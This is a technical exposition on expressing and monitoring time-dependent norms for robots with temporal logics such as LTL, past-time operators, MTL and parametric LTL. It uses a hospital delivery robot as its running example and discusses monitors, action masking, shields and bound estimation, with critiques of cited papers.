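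Any set of flags needs at least these 12 values. If one value stood for both a request 3 minutes old and a request 6 minutes old, a delivery 5 minutes later would get the same verdict in both cases, even though it would be on time for the first request and late for the second. For any other two of the 12 states, some sequence of later events would likewise require different verdicts.

So a static rule with added memory can express the same norm as a temporal formula, but the memory can be constructed systematically from the formula. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi show how to build an automaton from any formula of the logic, with states that are roughly its subformulas, and prove that the automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. This is an alternating automaton, which can follow several states at once, and converting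 it to an ordinary one can make it exponentially larger.

Lepri and colleagues designed their clocks by hand, and each pattern needs its own clock and proof. Their second pattern is a minimum separation, such as running the ventilator for at least two minutes between pauses. Its clock restarts at 0 when a pause ends, but its initial value must be two minutes, because an initial value of 0 would make the check report a violation before the ventilator's first pause. Deriving the memory from a formula rules out this kind of mistake, but a wrong formula will still produce the wrong automaton.

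### Memory for overlapping deadlines

The 12 states for one pending deadline fit into four bits. With overlapping deadlines, the number depends on how deliveries answer requests.

| How deliveries answer requests | States |
|---|---|
| One delivery answers every open request | 12 |
| Each delivery answers the oldest open request, with at most two open | 57 |
| Each delivery answers the oldest open request, with at most one new request per minute | 1,025 |
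| Three beds, each with its own requests and deliveries | 1,728 |

In the first row, only the oldest request matters. In the second row, the memory must hold the ages of all open requests. This takes one state for no requests, 10 for a single request, 45 for two requests of different ages, and one for "violated". In the third row, each of the last ten minutes may or may not have left an open request, which gives 2¹⁰ combinations, plus one state for "violated".

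A monitor can track obligations without listing these states. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes one that records the starting event, object and absolute deadline of each open obligation. In its example, a program must close every file within five seconds of opening it, and closing one file leaves the obligations for other files pending. On the ward, two records such as "bed 4, minute 10" and "bed 7, minute 14" would be enough. Even identifying one of the 1,728 states takes only 11 bits. The number of states is a problem mainly for a planner that has to search through them.

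Some norms about delay cannot be expressed with a fixed number of states. In *Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2026) compute average response time using a parent automaton that starts a child automaton at each request. The child counts steps until the answer, and the parent averages the counts. An ordinary automaton with fixed weights on its transitions cannot compute this average, because a single delay can be arbitrarily long.

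### A robot arm with a stored fact

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) give a working example of hand-made memory in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, where a stronger rule can override a weaker one. The centre cell is off limits unless a coloured sign is green. When the sign is yellow, the arm must first push the cube to a check-in cell. The sign then turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre so far, and red otherwise.

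When the cube arrives at the check-in cell, its position does not show whether it crossed the centre earlier. The rule for the red sign therefore has an extra premise, *visited(4)*, a stored fact that becomes true when the cube enters the centre and stays true. In LTL, the condition for a green sign is ¬*centre* U *check-in*, and an automaton for this formula must store the same fact. Once the sign is green, the static rule "green permits the centre" is enough, because the colour itself records that the cube checked in without entering the centre first.

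The planner uses a learned model of the world to predict the result of each push. Waldner and colleagues tested it on eight tasks with 50 variations each, for 400 runs per agent. A run counted as lawful if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell. An agent that discarded every push with a predicted violation obeyed the law in 64.7 percent of its runs, 5.9 times as often as an agent that ignored the law. When the cube was outside the centre, the first agent pushed it into the centre in 7.4 percent of its decisions while the ban applied, and in 53.5 percent while a green sign permitted it.

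Most of the violations came from perception errors. An agent with access to the cube's true position obeyed the law in 93 percent of its runs. When Waldner and colleagues added a 4-centimetre margin around the cube to allow for these errors, the law-abiding agent's compliance rate rose from 64.7 to 88.7 percent.

The experiment did not test a temporal formula, so it cannot show whether hand-made memory works worse than one. Both kinds of memory would be vulnerable to perception errors on a real robot. The simulator updated *visited(4)* from the cube's true position, but a real robot would have to rely on its own perception. For the law-abiding agent, the rule that orders the cube out of the centre took effect 129 times, and in 68 of these cases the cube was not in the centre. An error in *visited(4)* would last for the rest of the run, whereas the next observation can correct an error about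 the cube's present position.

Waldner and colleagues also rescored compliance with the ban on the centre cell, using the same runs. The law-abiding agent complied in 83.3 percent of runs when they checked the whole cube only at the discrete steps where it lay at rest, but in 65.5 percent when they checked its whole path. One push can carry the cube across a corner of the centre between two lawful resting places. The ban is the static rule G ¬*centre*, so the difference comes from which moments count as states of the trace, not from memory. A designer who uses temporal formulas also has to choose those moments.

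### Rules with explicit times

Rules can also refer to the past by naming times. In the temporal defeasible logic of Governatori and colleagues, every fact and obligation carries a time point or an interval. Their rules for an invoice with a 30-day term, adapted to the ward, are:

1. A request at time t creates an obligation to deliver from t onwards.
2. If the obligation is in force at t and the robot delivers at t, the obligation ends at t + 1.
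3. If a request came at t and the obligation to deliver is in force at t + 11, there is a violation at t + 11.

For the late delivery, these rules give a violation at minute 11 and end the obligation at minute 14. They are not static, because their premises can refer to any time in the dated record, which replaces the automaton's state.

The third rule contains a mistake. Suppose a request comes at minute 0, the robot delivers at minute 5, and another request comes at minute 8. At minute 11 the obligation to deliver is in force because of the second request. This and the request at minute 0 satisfy rule 3, so the program reports a violation although the robot was never late. The original rules have the same fault when a customer pays one invoice on time and then receives another before day 31. The automaton for the delivery norm avoids this fault by returning to "no open request" at minute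 5. The rules would work if each obligation identified its request.

Other rule languages treat the deadline as data. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* gives each obligation a start time and a deadline, such as a doctor's duty due 12 hours after a hospital stay ends. In *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021), a rule computes the deadline from the time of activation, and its expiry is an event that can trigger consequences.

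Explicit times need not make reasoning much harder. *Temporal extensions to defeasible logic* (Governatori and Terenziani, 2007) adds lasting facts and delays between premise and conclusion, and proves that the logic keeps its original computational properties. But *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) points out that temporal defeasible logic still lacks an implemented theorem prover. The logic in the 2025 paper uses a "repeater", an atom that renews a duty at each step until a stopping condition holds or another rule cancels it. For example, it can renew the duty to stay in quarantine from a positive test until a negative one. A repeater is a flag, but general axioms determine how it changes. Programs in a restricted part of this logic translate into LTL formulas of polynomial size.

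*A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications* (2021) shows how LTL with past operators and propositions of the form *time = m* can also state that something is true at time m, or at some moment between m and n. For the ward, F≤10 is more convenient because one formula covers every request.

### What LTL cannot count

LTL has a limit of its own, apart from the objection in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that it may be unsuited to representing obligations at all. Suppose the robot must check on a patient at every second minute, starting at minute 0, and may also check at other times. Let p mean that the robot is checking. A tempting formula is

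p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p),

but this forces the robot to alternate, so it wrongly rejects a robot that checks every minute. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proves that no LTL formula is right:

1. Consider the traces in which p is true in the first i states, false in the next one, and true forever after.
2. A formula with n next operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i > n. Wolper proves this by induction on the structure of the formula.
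3. Counting from 0, the one false state is at position i. The robot therefore breaks the norm if i is even and keeps it if i is odd.
4. For i = n + 1 and i = n + 2, the formula has the same truth value, but the robot keeps the norm in one case and breaks it in the other.

The proof works for any period of two or more steps, so LTL cannot require a check at minutes 0, 10, 20 and so on forever. With one state per minute, MTL cannot either, because its formulas abbreviate LTL formulas. Both can require a check in every stretch of ten minutes, with the formula G F≤9 *check*. But a robot that checks at minutes 0, 7, 14 and so on satisfies that formula and misses minute 10. For an eight-hour shift, a designer can list the 48 required minutes.

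The limit also applies to finite traces of unknown length. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that LTLf can express exactly what star-free regular expressions can, and these allow complement but not unrestricted repetition. LTLf therefore cannot state that a trace has an even number of states. The delivery automaton only has to count up to ten after a request, whereas an automaton for the periodic check must keep cycling through ten states regardless of what happens on the ward.

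Adding memory solves this problem too. Wolper uses a hidden proposition q that starts true and flips at every step, and requires G(q → p). If the ward's clock supplies a proposition *tenth-minute*, the periodic check can be written as the static rule G(*tenth-minute* → *check*).

The alternative is a language with repetition. Linear dynamic logic has formulas [ρ]φ, where ρ is a regular expression, and such a formula requires φ to hold after every stretch of the trace that matches ρ. The check at every second minute is

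[(true; true)*] p,

and a ten-minute period needs ten copies of "true" in the brackets. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) explains that, over infinite traces, this logic has the full power of regular expressions for such traces. For the finite version, De Giacomo and Vardi prove that checking whether a formula is satisfiable remains PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTLf. Their automaton construction and its correctness proof cover this larger logic, so a designer can also derive the memory for a periodic norm from its formula.

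## Norms that depend on what has already happened

Many social norms restrict an action because of something that happened earlier in the trace. For example, if a patient has asked the robot to leave, it should stay out until someone invites it back. The deadline formulas start from a trigger and constrain what happens afterward. These norms are easier to express by starting from the action and checking what came before it, using past-time operators that mirror next, eventually, always and until.

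### Four past operators

At position *i* of a trace:

- Y φ ("previously") holds if *i* is not the first position and φ holds at *i* − 1.
- O φ ("once") holds if φ holds at *i* or at some earlier position.
- H φ ("historically") holds if φ holds at *i* and at every earlier position.
- φ S ψ ("since") holds if ψ holds at some position *j*, at or before *i*, and φ holds at every position after *j* up to and including *i*.

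The timed forms limit how far back the operator reaches. O≤10 φ means that φ holds now or held at some moment in the last 10 minutes, and H≤10 φ means that φ has held throughout that time. In φ S≤10 ψ, the moment when ψ held must lie within the last 10 minutes.

Let *dismiss* mean that someone asks the robot to leave. Four norms for the ward are then:

| Norm | Formula |
|---|---|
| Do not re-enter after a dismissal unless someone has invited you since | G(enter → ¬(¬invite S dismiss)) |
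| Do not repeat a question you asked in the last 10 minutes | G(ask → ¬Y O≤9 ask) |
| Discuss a diagnosis with visitors only if the patient has consented and not withdrawn consent since | G(discuss → (¬withdraw S consent)) |
| Vacuum only in a room that has been empty for 5 minutes | G(vacuum → H≤5 empty) |

The norm against repeating a question needs the operator Y because O ("once") includes the present, so without Y every question would count as a repetition of itself. Y evaluates O≤9 one minute earlier, so together they cover the previous 10 minutes.

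"Since" does not require its left side to hold at the position where its right side holds. If a dismissal and an invitation occur in the same minute, the robot must therefore stay out, which is the cautious result. But if consent and withdrawal occur in the same minute, the robot may talk, which is not cautious. Replacing *consent* with *consent* ∧ ¬*withdraw* prevents consent from counting when it is withdrawn in the same minute.

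Looking back can also remove an unintended demand. Kasenberg and Scheutz have a norm against talking to people while they are speaking, G(¬talk U ¬speaking) in simplified notation. This requires the person to stop speaking, which, like the arrival of morning in *quiet* U *morning*, is outside the robot's control. G(talk → ¬speaking) constrains only the robot. With one state per second, G(talk → H≤2 ¬speaking) also makes the robot wait for a short pause.

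### One stored bit per operator

A program can evaluate a past formula without keeping the trace. Each operator's value follows from the current state and one value from the state before:

- O φ is true now if φ is true now or O φ was true before.
- H φ is true now if φ is true now and H φ was true before.
- φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true before.
- Y φ is true now if φ was true before.

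Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, turned these rules into a program generator for testing software at NASA. For any untimed past formula, it generates a monitor that evaluates the formula from the innermost subformulas outwards at each step. The basic version stores the value of every subformula, but they note that one bit per temporal operator is enough. Their example formula has nine subformulas and three temporal operators, so it needs three bits. The monitor's running time is proportional to the trace length times the formula size.

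The re-entry norm needs one bit of memory to record whether ¬invite S dismiss is true, meaning that the robot has been dismissed and nobody has invited it in since. In the following trace, the robot comes back a minute after its first dismissal, and someone later invites it in.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | enter | dismiss | enter | dismiss | invite | enter |
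| Stored bit | none | false | true | true | true | false |
| ¬invite S dismiss | false | true | true | true | false | false |
| enter → ¬(¬invite S dismiss) | true | true | false | true | true | true |

The new value in each column becomes the stored bit in the next column. Minutes 2 and 5 have the same label, so only the stored bit distinguishes the violation from the lawful entry. The bit serves the same purpose as a memory flag added by hand, but its update rule comes from the formula.

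Under the definition above, Y φ is false in the first state. Havelund and Roşu instead give Y φ the present value of φ there, as if the first state had lasted forever, because monitoring may start in the middle of a run, and "previously the gate was up" and "previously the gate was down" should not both be false. This works well for lasting conditions such as the position of a gate, but badly for events. Under their convention, a robot that asks a question in the first minute counts as having asked it before, so its first question breaks the untimed norm G(ask → ¬Y O ask).

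### The memory that time bounds need

For a timed operator, the window shrinks by a minute with each step back. O≤9 *ask* is true now if *ask* is true now or O≤8 *ask* was true a minute ago, which depends on O≤7 *ask*, and so on. Thati and Roşu (2003), in *Monitoring Algorithms for Metric Temporal Logic Specifications*, store a value for the formula at each of these window lengths. If a formula has only past operators under an outer G, their monitor needs memory proportional to the size of the formula plus the sum of its time bounds.

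A counter saves memory when the time window extends to the present. For O≤9 *ask*, the monitor stores only the number of minutes since the last question, from 0 to 9, or the value "longer ago". These 11 values fit into four bits. If the norm concerns a question *exactly* 10 minutes ago, the monitor needs ten bits instead of a counter, because every question in the last ten minutes will matter at some later minute.

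Monitoring future operators can take far more memory. If *m* is roughly the size of the formula plus its time bounds, Thati and Roşu's general algorithm needs memory on the order of *m* · 2^*m*. They also prove that, for some formulas with future operators, every monitor needs close to exponential memory.

### Shorter formulas and smaller automata

Past operators do not let LTL express any new norms. Over traces with a first state, every LTL formula with past operators has an equivalent without them. For example, G(discuss → O consent) is equivalent to

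¬(¬consent U (discuss ∧ ¬consent)),

which denies that a discussion ever comes before any consent. Tumova and colleagues define LTL with future operators only, and lose no norms by doing so.

The difference is in length. Markey (2003), in *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct*, settled a question that had been open for twenty years by proving what the title states. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, compare LTLf with pure-past LTL, which has no future operators and evaluates its formulas at the last state of a finite trace. Their main example can be read as a norm about doors: at some later moment of the shift, all *n* doors must be open or closed exactly as they were in the first state. Let *first* abbreviate ¬Y true, which holds only in the first state. The pure-past formula is

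O(Y true ∧ (door₁ ↔ O(first ∧ door₁)) ∧ … ∧ (doorₙ ↔ O(first ∧ doorₙ))).

Consider a norm that requires all the doors to be back in their original positions at the same moment. An LTLf formula cannot refer back to the first state from a later one, and it cannot treat each door separately, because the doors might return to their original positions at different moments. The obvious solution is to list every combination of positions and require the one that holds at the start to recur, which for 20 doors means over a million cases. A formula with past operators can instead compare each door's current position with its original one, so it grows by one short comparison per door. The published version of this formula lacks the condition Y true, which holds in every state except the first, so a trace that begins with every door proposition false satisfies it immediately.

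Artale and colleagues prove that every LTLf formula for this property has a length exponential in *n*. Their printed proof contains a false step. It says that any automaton for "some two states match" needs doubly exponentially many states, but a nondeterministic automaton can guess the first of the two states and remember only that one combination. The result still holds, because the argument works for the opposite property:

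1. Suppose a short LTLf formula said "no later state matches the first". With G in front, it would say "no two states match".
2. An automaton for "no two states match" has to remember which of the 2ⁿ combinations have occurred, so it needs doubly exponentially many states.
3. An LTLf formula has a nondeterministic automaton whose size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. The formula must therefore have exponential length.
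4. Negating a formula hardly changes its length, so the norm about the doors needs exponential length too.

Reading the traces backwards gives the reverse result. LTLf formulas can be exponentially shorter than pure-past LTL formulas for properties such as "some earlier state matches the last one", so neither language is always more compact.

The past form has a clearer advantage when norms are translated into automata. A pure-past formula with *k* temporal operators has at most 2^*k* combinations of stored bits, and each combination, together with the current label, determines the next. These combinations are the states of a deterministic automaton of single exponential size, whereas an LTLf formula can need one of double exponential size. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, attribute this advantage to past formulas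 scanning the trace backwards. They warn that designers gain the advantage only if they write the norm in past form from the start. The best known upper bound for translating an LTLf formula into past form is triply exponential, according to Artale and colleagues.

Ordinary planning programs can also handle goals written in pure-past linear temporal logic. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) encodes these goals without adding actions, and the number of extra propositions is at most linear in the size of the goal.

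A monitor can also detect every violation of a norm of the form "always, a condition on the past", because such norms are safety properties. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) shows that, if any condition on finite beginnings is allowed, the properties of this form are exactly the safety properties.

### Safe distance after another car cuts in

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use past operators for rules on German motorways. They combined the road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and consulted lawyers. A driver must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but if another car cuts in and makes the gap too small, the driver needs time to restore it. In slightly simplified notation, the rule for each other vehicle is

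G((same-lane ∧ in-front ∧ ¬O≤3s (cut-in ∧ Y ¬cut-in)) → safe-distance).

The part *cut-in* ∧ Y ¬*cut-in* is true only at the moment a cut-in starts. "Once" keeps the exception in force for the next 3.0 seconds, by which time the driver must have restored the distance. Maierhofer and colleagues chose the 3.0-second parameter.

The safe distance depends on the speeds of both cars, how hard they can brake and how fast the rear driver reacts:

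distance = v²ᵣₑₐᵣ / (2 · 10.0) − v²_front / (2 · 10.5) + 0.3 · vᵣₑₐᵣ

Speeds are in metres per second, 10.0 and 10.5 are the assumed braking rates in metres per second squared, and 0.3 is the reaction time in seconds. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the required gap is only about 11 metres. The short reaction time suits an automated car better than a human driver.

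Maierhofer and colleagues ran their monitor on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drones. Even with these lenient parameters, only 62.92 percent of the vehicles obeyed the safe-distance rule throughout, while 77.92 percent obeyed the speed rule, which also covers stopping within the field of view. Overall, 36.56 percent obeyed all eight rules tested. The three rules on stopping, on reversing or turning, and on emergency lanes had 100 percent compliance because the relevant situations never occurred.

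Some of the distance violations may come from how the formula handles past events. Each recording lasts only several seconds. If a recording begins one second after a cut-in, it doesn't include the start of the cut-in, so the monitor applies the full distance requirement immediately. The 3-second grace period also runs from the start of the manoeuvre, so it expires before a car that takes four seconds to change lanes has finished. The formula can also extend the grace period, because the driver behind gets another 3 seconds if the car drifts back and cuts in again.

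Other work extends the method to new rules. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) covers German intersections with and without signals. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses LTL. A later paper, *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, objects that both the motorway rules and Esterle's lack evidence that they help real automated driving systems. The motorway evaluation does not provide that evidence, because it measured how human drivers behaved rather than using the rules to control a car.

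One motorway rule also depends on what happens later. A car must not move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead on the access ramp is about to enter the motorway. The formula uses the operator F to express "about to enter" as "will at some later time be on the main carriageway". A program can check this on a recording, but a car on the road cannot determine it in advance. On a long recording, the formula would also forbid the car to move right several minutes after the other vehicle had merged, because neither of its two F operators has a time limit.

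### Past formulas as guards on actions

A robot can also use past formulas to determine which actions are available before it acts. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) applies this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. A designer writes one pure-past formula for each action. At every step, both during and after training, the agent may choose only actions whose formulas are true.

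The agent learns in a product where each state combines the agent's own state with the current truth values of all subformulas in the mask. These values summarize the relevant history, so a policy over the product needs no other memory. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in the product is also optimal among all policies that obey the mask. The mask can use facts that are not in the agent's own state.

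In one of their experiments, a robot on a 5-by-5 grid serves drinks and snacks to four guests. It must not give alcohol to children or serve any guest a second drink or a second snack, but it cannot recognize children and does not remember whom it has served. The mask has this information. It permits serving if, for some guest *g* in the robot's cell,

(food ∧ ¬O served-food-*g*) ∨ (drink ∧ ¬O served-drink-*g* ∧ ¬(minor-*g* ∧ alcohol)).

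Varricchione and colleagues compared the masked robot with one with a restraining bolt, which gives extra reward for satisfying a temporal formula but blocks no actions. Over ten runs of 4,000 episodes, the masked robot learned to complete all four deliveries sooner and earned a higher median reward. The robot with the restraining bolt committed a median of 164.5 violations, while the mask makes violations impossible by design. The faster learning fits an earlier finding that agents need fewer trials to learn when they have fewer actions to choose from.

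Their other experiment uses a boat that should circle a track clockwise past four checkpoints. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for reaching a checkpoint from the correct side, so an ordinary learner discovers that it can earn points by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. The mask permits a move west only if the last checkpoint was south or east:

¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east).

The formulas for the other directions are similar. The masked agent learned to complete laps correctly and reached the optimal score, while the ordinary learner scored 0 because it made as many anticlockwise moves as clockwise ones. But as printed, all four formulas are false until the boat has reached a checkpoint, so a boat that started between checkpoints could not move. The "weak since" of Havelund and Roşu avoids this problem because it is also true if its left side has held from the beginning.

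Luchi (2025), in *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends the method to several agents. The main drawback of masking for norms is that a masked agent cannot break them. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, class masking as safe reinforcement learning and use penalties instead, because agents can violate norms. On the ward, a mask for the re-entry norm would keep the robot out even if the patient who dismissed it had fallen and needed help. The designer would have to foresee that exception and write it into the formula.

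### Acting before the deadline

A past formula can detect that the delivery is overdue:

overdue = ¬deliver S≥10 (request ∧ ¬deliver).

On the example trace, this formula is true from minute 10 until the medicine arrives at minute 13, so it can trigger the report to the nurse. It is useless as a guard on the robot's actions, because once it becomes true, no action can prevent the violation.

Suppose the trip from the pharmacy takes 4 minutes, so the robot must leave by minute 6. A mask could enforce this by forbidding the robot to wait once ¬deliver S≥6 (request ∧ ¬deliver) is true. The formula still refers only to the past, but the number 6 comes from a prediction of how long the trip will take. If the pharmacy moves, the designer has to change the mask even though the norm is the same.

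Varricchione and colleagues' mask for a hot-water tank contains similar predictions. The level must stay between 1 and 99 litres, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The mask permits "open" only up to 93 litres, which is right for the worst case because the tank can gain 2 litres per second, or 6 litres before the valve may close again. But if the agent has to choose "open" or "close" every second, the published mask can leave it without a permitted action. If it opens the valve at 93 litres, the tank may hold 95 a second later. "Open" is then forbidden because the level is above 93 litres, and "close" is forbidden because three seconds have not passed. A separate limit of 97 litres for *keeping* the valve open would solve this.

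A guard can make such predictions itself by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. Alechina, Bulling, Dastani and Logan (2015) study this approach in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*. On the ward, the guard would block an action if every continuation led to a violation within the next *k* minutes. The lookahead must be at least as long as the robot's trip. With *k* = 3, the guard at minute 6 checks only as far as minute 9, finds no violation and lets the robot wait. At minute 7 it detects the violation at minute 10, but the robot can no longer arrive in time. With *k* = 4, at minute 6 the guard already detects the violation and makes the robot leave.

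A *shield* is a guard that removes the need to choose *k*. A program computes it from a future-time safety formula and a model of the environment, by solving a game in which the agent must avoid violations forever. This can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a pure-past mask can reproduce any shield if the mask has access to the state of the shield's model. Past formulas can therefore express when to leave the pharmacy, but someone has to work out when that is first. Varricchione and colleagues recommend masks when the permission to act depends on the past, and shields when the norm restricts what may happen later.

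No such guard can guarantee that the robot meets its deadline when the outcome depends on chance. If the lift comes within each minute with probability 0.7, and the rest of the trip takes 4 minutes, a robot that calls the lift at minute 0 will be late with probability 0.3⁶, or about 0.07 percent. A guard that required certainty of arriving on time would have to block every action from the start.

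## Giving "promptly" and "soon" a time bound

Every deadline so far has been a number of minutes or an event. A ward's rules may use only phrases like "bring the medicine promptly" or "stay with the patient for a while", which a program cannot check until someone decides what they mean. A designer can leave the number unspecified, require only that some number exists, estimate one from past deliveries, or replace the sharp limit with a sliding scale.

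### A variable in place of the number

Alur, Etessami and colleagues (1999), in *Parametric Temporal Logic for Model Measuring*, put a variable where a timed formula has a number. In their parametric linear temporal logic (PLTL), the norm becomes

G(request → F≤x deliver).

*Optimal Bounds in Parametric LTL Games* (Zimmermann, 2011) builds formulas from atomic propositions and their negations, using "and", "or", X, U, R and two parametric operators, F≤x and G≤y. Assigning a natural number to each variable gives an ordinary timed formula such as G(request → F≤10 deliver).

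If the norm holds with x = 13, it also holds with x = 14, because the longer window contains the shorter one. So either no value of x works or every value from some minimum upwards does. For the late delivery, the minimum is 13. For G≤y, by contrast, the largest value that works is the informative one, because a condition that lasts 14 minutes also lasts 13. Negation would swap the two cases, which is why the grammar allows it only on atomic propositions.

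This monotonicity makes the best bound easy to find. In *Monitoring Parametric Temporal Logic*, Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Peled find it by binary search on a recorded trace. For an eight-hour shift with one state per minute, nine evaluations of the formula are enough to find the longest wait.

A formula with two variables may have no single best answer. For example, "soon, stay with the patient for a while" can be written F≤x G≤y *bedside*. If a robot is at the bedside from minute 3 to minute 5 and again from minute 8 to minute 18, its trace satisfies the formula with x = 3 and y = 2, and also with x = 8 and y = 10. The second pair gives a longer stay but a later start. Faymonville and colleagues have the designer rank the variables, so that the program optimizes the most important one first.

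The same variable cannot appear in both kinds of operator. The formula G≤x ¬*deliver* ∧ X F≤x *deliver* holds only if the next delivery is exactly x + 1 minutes away. For the late delivery, it holds at x = 12 but not at 11 or 13, so it is not monotonic in x. Zimmermann notes that even checking a system against such formulas is undecidable.

Measuring while the robot runs can be harder than measuring afterwards. For the plain delivery norm, a monitor needs only the age of the oldest open request and the longest wait so far. Now suppose that an apology can take the place of a prompt delivery:

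G(request → (F≤x deliver ∨ F≤y apologize)).

If x has priority, one slow delivery late in the shift can raise x, and earlier requests that had relied on an apology may then count as promptly delivered. The monitor has to store the apology times for those requests until this is settled. Faymonville and colleagues prove that no online algorithm can monitor a formula of this shape using memory logarithmic in the length of the trace.

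For a model of the robot rather than a recorded trace, deciding whether some, infinitely many or all valuations make every trace satisfy a PLTL formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL. Alur and colleagues also find, within the same complexity, the valuation that makes the largest variable as small as possible. Zimmermann extends the results to games, in which the robot must keep the norm whatever lifts and trolleys do. Finding the best bound that the robot can enforce takes doubly exponential time, as solving these games does for plain LTL. The proof gives an upper limit for the search, but that limit contains the factor 2^(2^(75(n+1))), where *n* is the number of distinct subformulas, so the inner exponent is 450 for *n* = 5.

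The best x is the shortest time limit that the robot can always meet, and it depends on the robot and its building. If it is 40 minutes, nobody on the ward will call that prompt. The calculation is more useful for checking a limit that the ward has chosen. If the ward chooses 10 minutes and the best x is 12, the robot cannot always comply.

### Requiring only that a bound exists

Designers often write "eventually" when they mean "within a time limit I can't specify yet". In *From Liveness to Promptness*, Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi give this meaning its own operator, "prompt-eventually", written Fp. A robot satisfies G(request → Fp deliver) if there is one number *k* such that all its traces satisfy G(request → F≤k deliver).

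Suppose the robot takes 1 minute to fulfil the first request, 2 minutes for the second and *n* minutes for the *n*th, and each request comes after the previous delivery. Every patient gets the medicine, so the trace satisfies G(request → F deliver). But the prompt norm is false on this trace, because for any bound of *k* minutes, request number *k* + 1 takes *k* + 1 minutes.

Kupferman and colleagues remark that promptness plays no role on a single trace, because any wait that ends has a finite length. This holds for one request, but under G a single trace can contain infinitely many requests, and their waits may have no common upper bound.

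A robot with finitely many states cannot produce this trace and still satisfy the plain norm on all its traces. If a wait lasted longer than the number of states, some state would recur during the wait, and the robot could repeat that loop forever without delivering. So for the bare delivery norm and a finite model, "eventually" already implies "promptly". The difference returns once the designer assumes a cooperative environment, as in

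GF lift → G(request → F deliver).

This means the robot doesn't have to deliver if the lift stops coming. A robot that calls the lift at once and rides it satisfies the formula. If Fp replaces the last F, the same robot fails, because the lift can come infinitely often and still take longer than any given *k*. Making the assumption prompt too fixes this. If the lift always comes within *k* minutes and the rest of the trip takes 4 minutes, the robot delivers within *k* + 4 minutes. Kupferman and colleagues show how to check such pairs of assumption and guarantee, also in PSPACE.

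Their method checks whether a bound exists without computing its value. It adds a proposition that colours every state green or red, and requires that both colours recur forever and that each prompt eventuality come true no later than the second change of colour. If each block of one colour lasts ten minutes and the first starts at the request, the medicine at minute 13 arrives during the second block, which is soon enough. If a controller with *n* states satisfies the coloured formula, no block can last longer than *n* + 1 steps, since a longer one would contain a loop that the controller could repeat forever without changing colour. Therefore, no wait exceeds 2*n* + 2 steps.

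This does not help a patient who wants to know when the medicine will come. The bound can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Kupferman and colleagues describe a formula of size proportional to *n* that makes an *n*-bit counter promptly reach its maximum. With 20 bits and one step per minute, this takes almost two years. A nurse cannot show that the robot has violated the norm either, because however long a patient has waited, some larger *k* is still possible. The logic also has no way to negate Fp, so a designer cannot write a violation specification that would trigger a penalty or a report. Prompt-LTL is a reasonable check on a design, but as a norm it has the same defect as the unbounded "eventually".

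### Estimating the bound from past deliveries

If nobody can define "promptly", perhaps we can infer a time bound from the ward's past practice. In *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012) derive a formula from observed behaviour. In parametric STL, a variable can replace a time bound or a threshold such as the 40-decibel limit. The *validity domain* of a signal is the set of variable values for which the signal satisfies the formula. For several signals, the program takes the intersection of their validity domains. The smallest values in that intersection give the tightest formula that fits all the observed signals.

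Here are five deliveries, the last of them the late one, with the formula F≤s *deliver* read from each request:

| Delivery | Delay in minutes | Values of s that fit | Tightest bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 and above | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 and above | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 and above | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 and above | 8 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 and above | 13 |

One late trip raises the bound from 8 to 13 minutes, while the median delay stays at 7. More data cannot lower the bound again, because each new trace can only remove values from the intersection. Under the mined norm, the robot that arrived at minute 13 therefore counts as on time.

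The method assumes that every recorded trace is acceptable. Asarin and colleagues learn from positive examples only, and had in mind uses such as describing biological data, where an observed signal cannot be wrong. But a robot's record can contain violations. Tumova and colleagues mention methods that learn formulas from bad examples as well as good ones. If a nurse marks the first four deliveries as prompt and the fifth as not, every whole number from 8 to 12 fits, including the ward's 10. That range depends mostly on the label, and the nurse who gave it already had some idea of what "promptly" meant.

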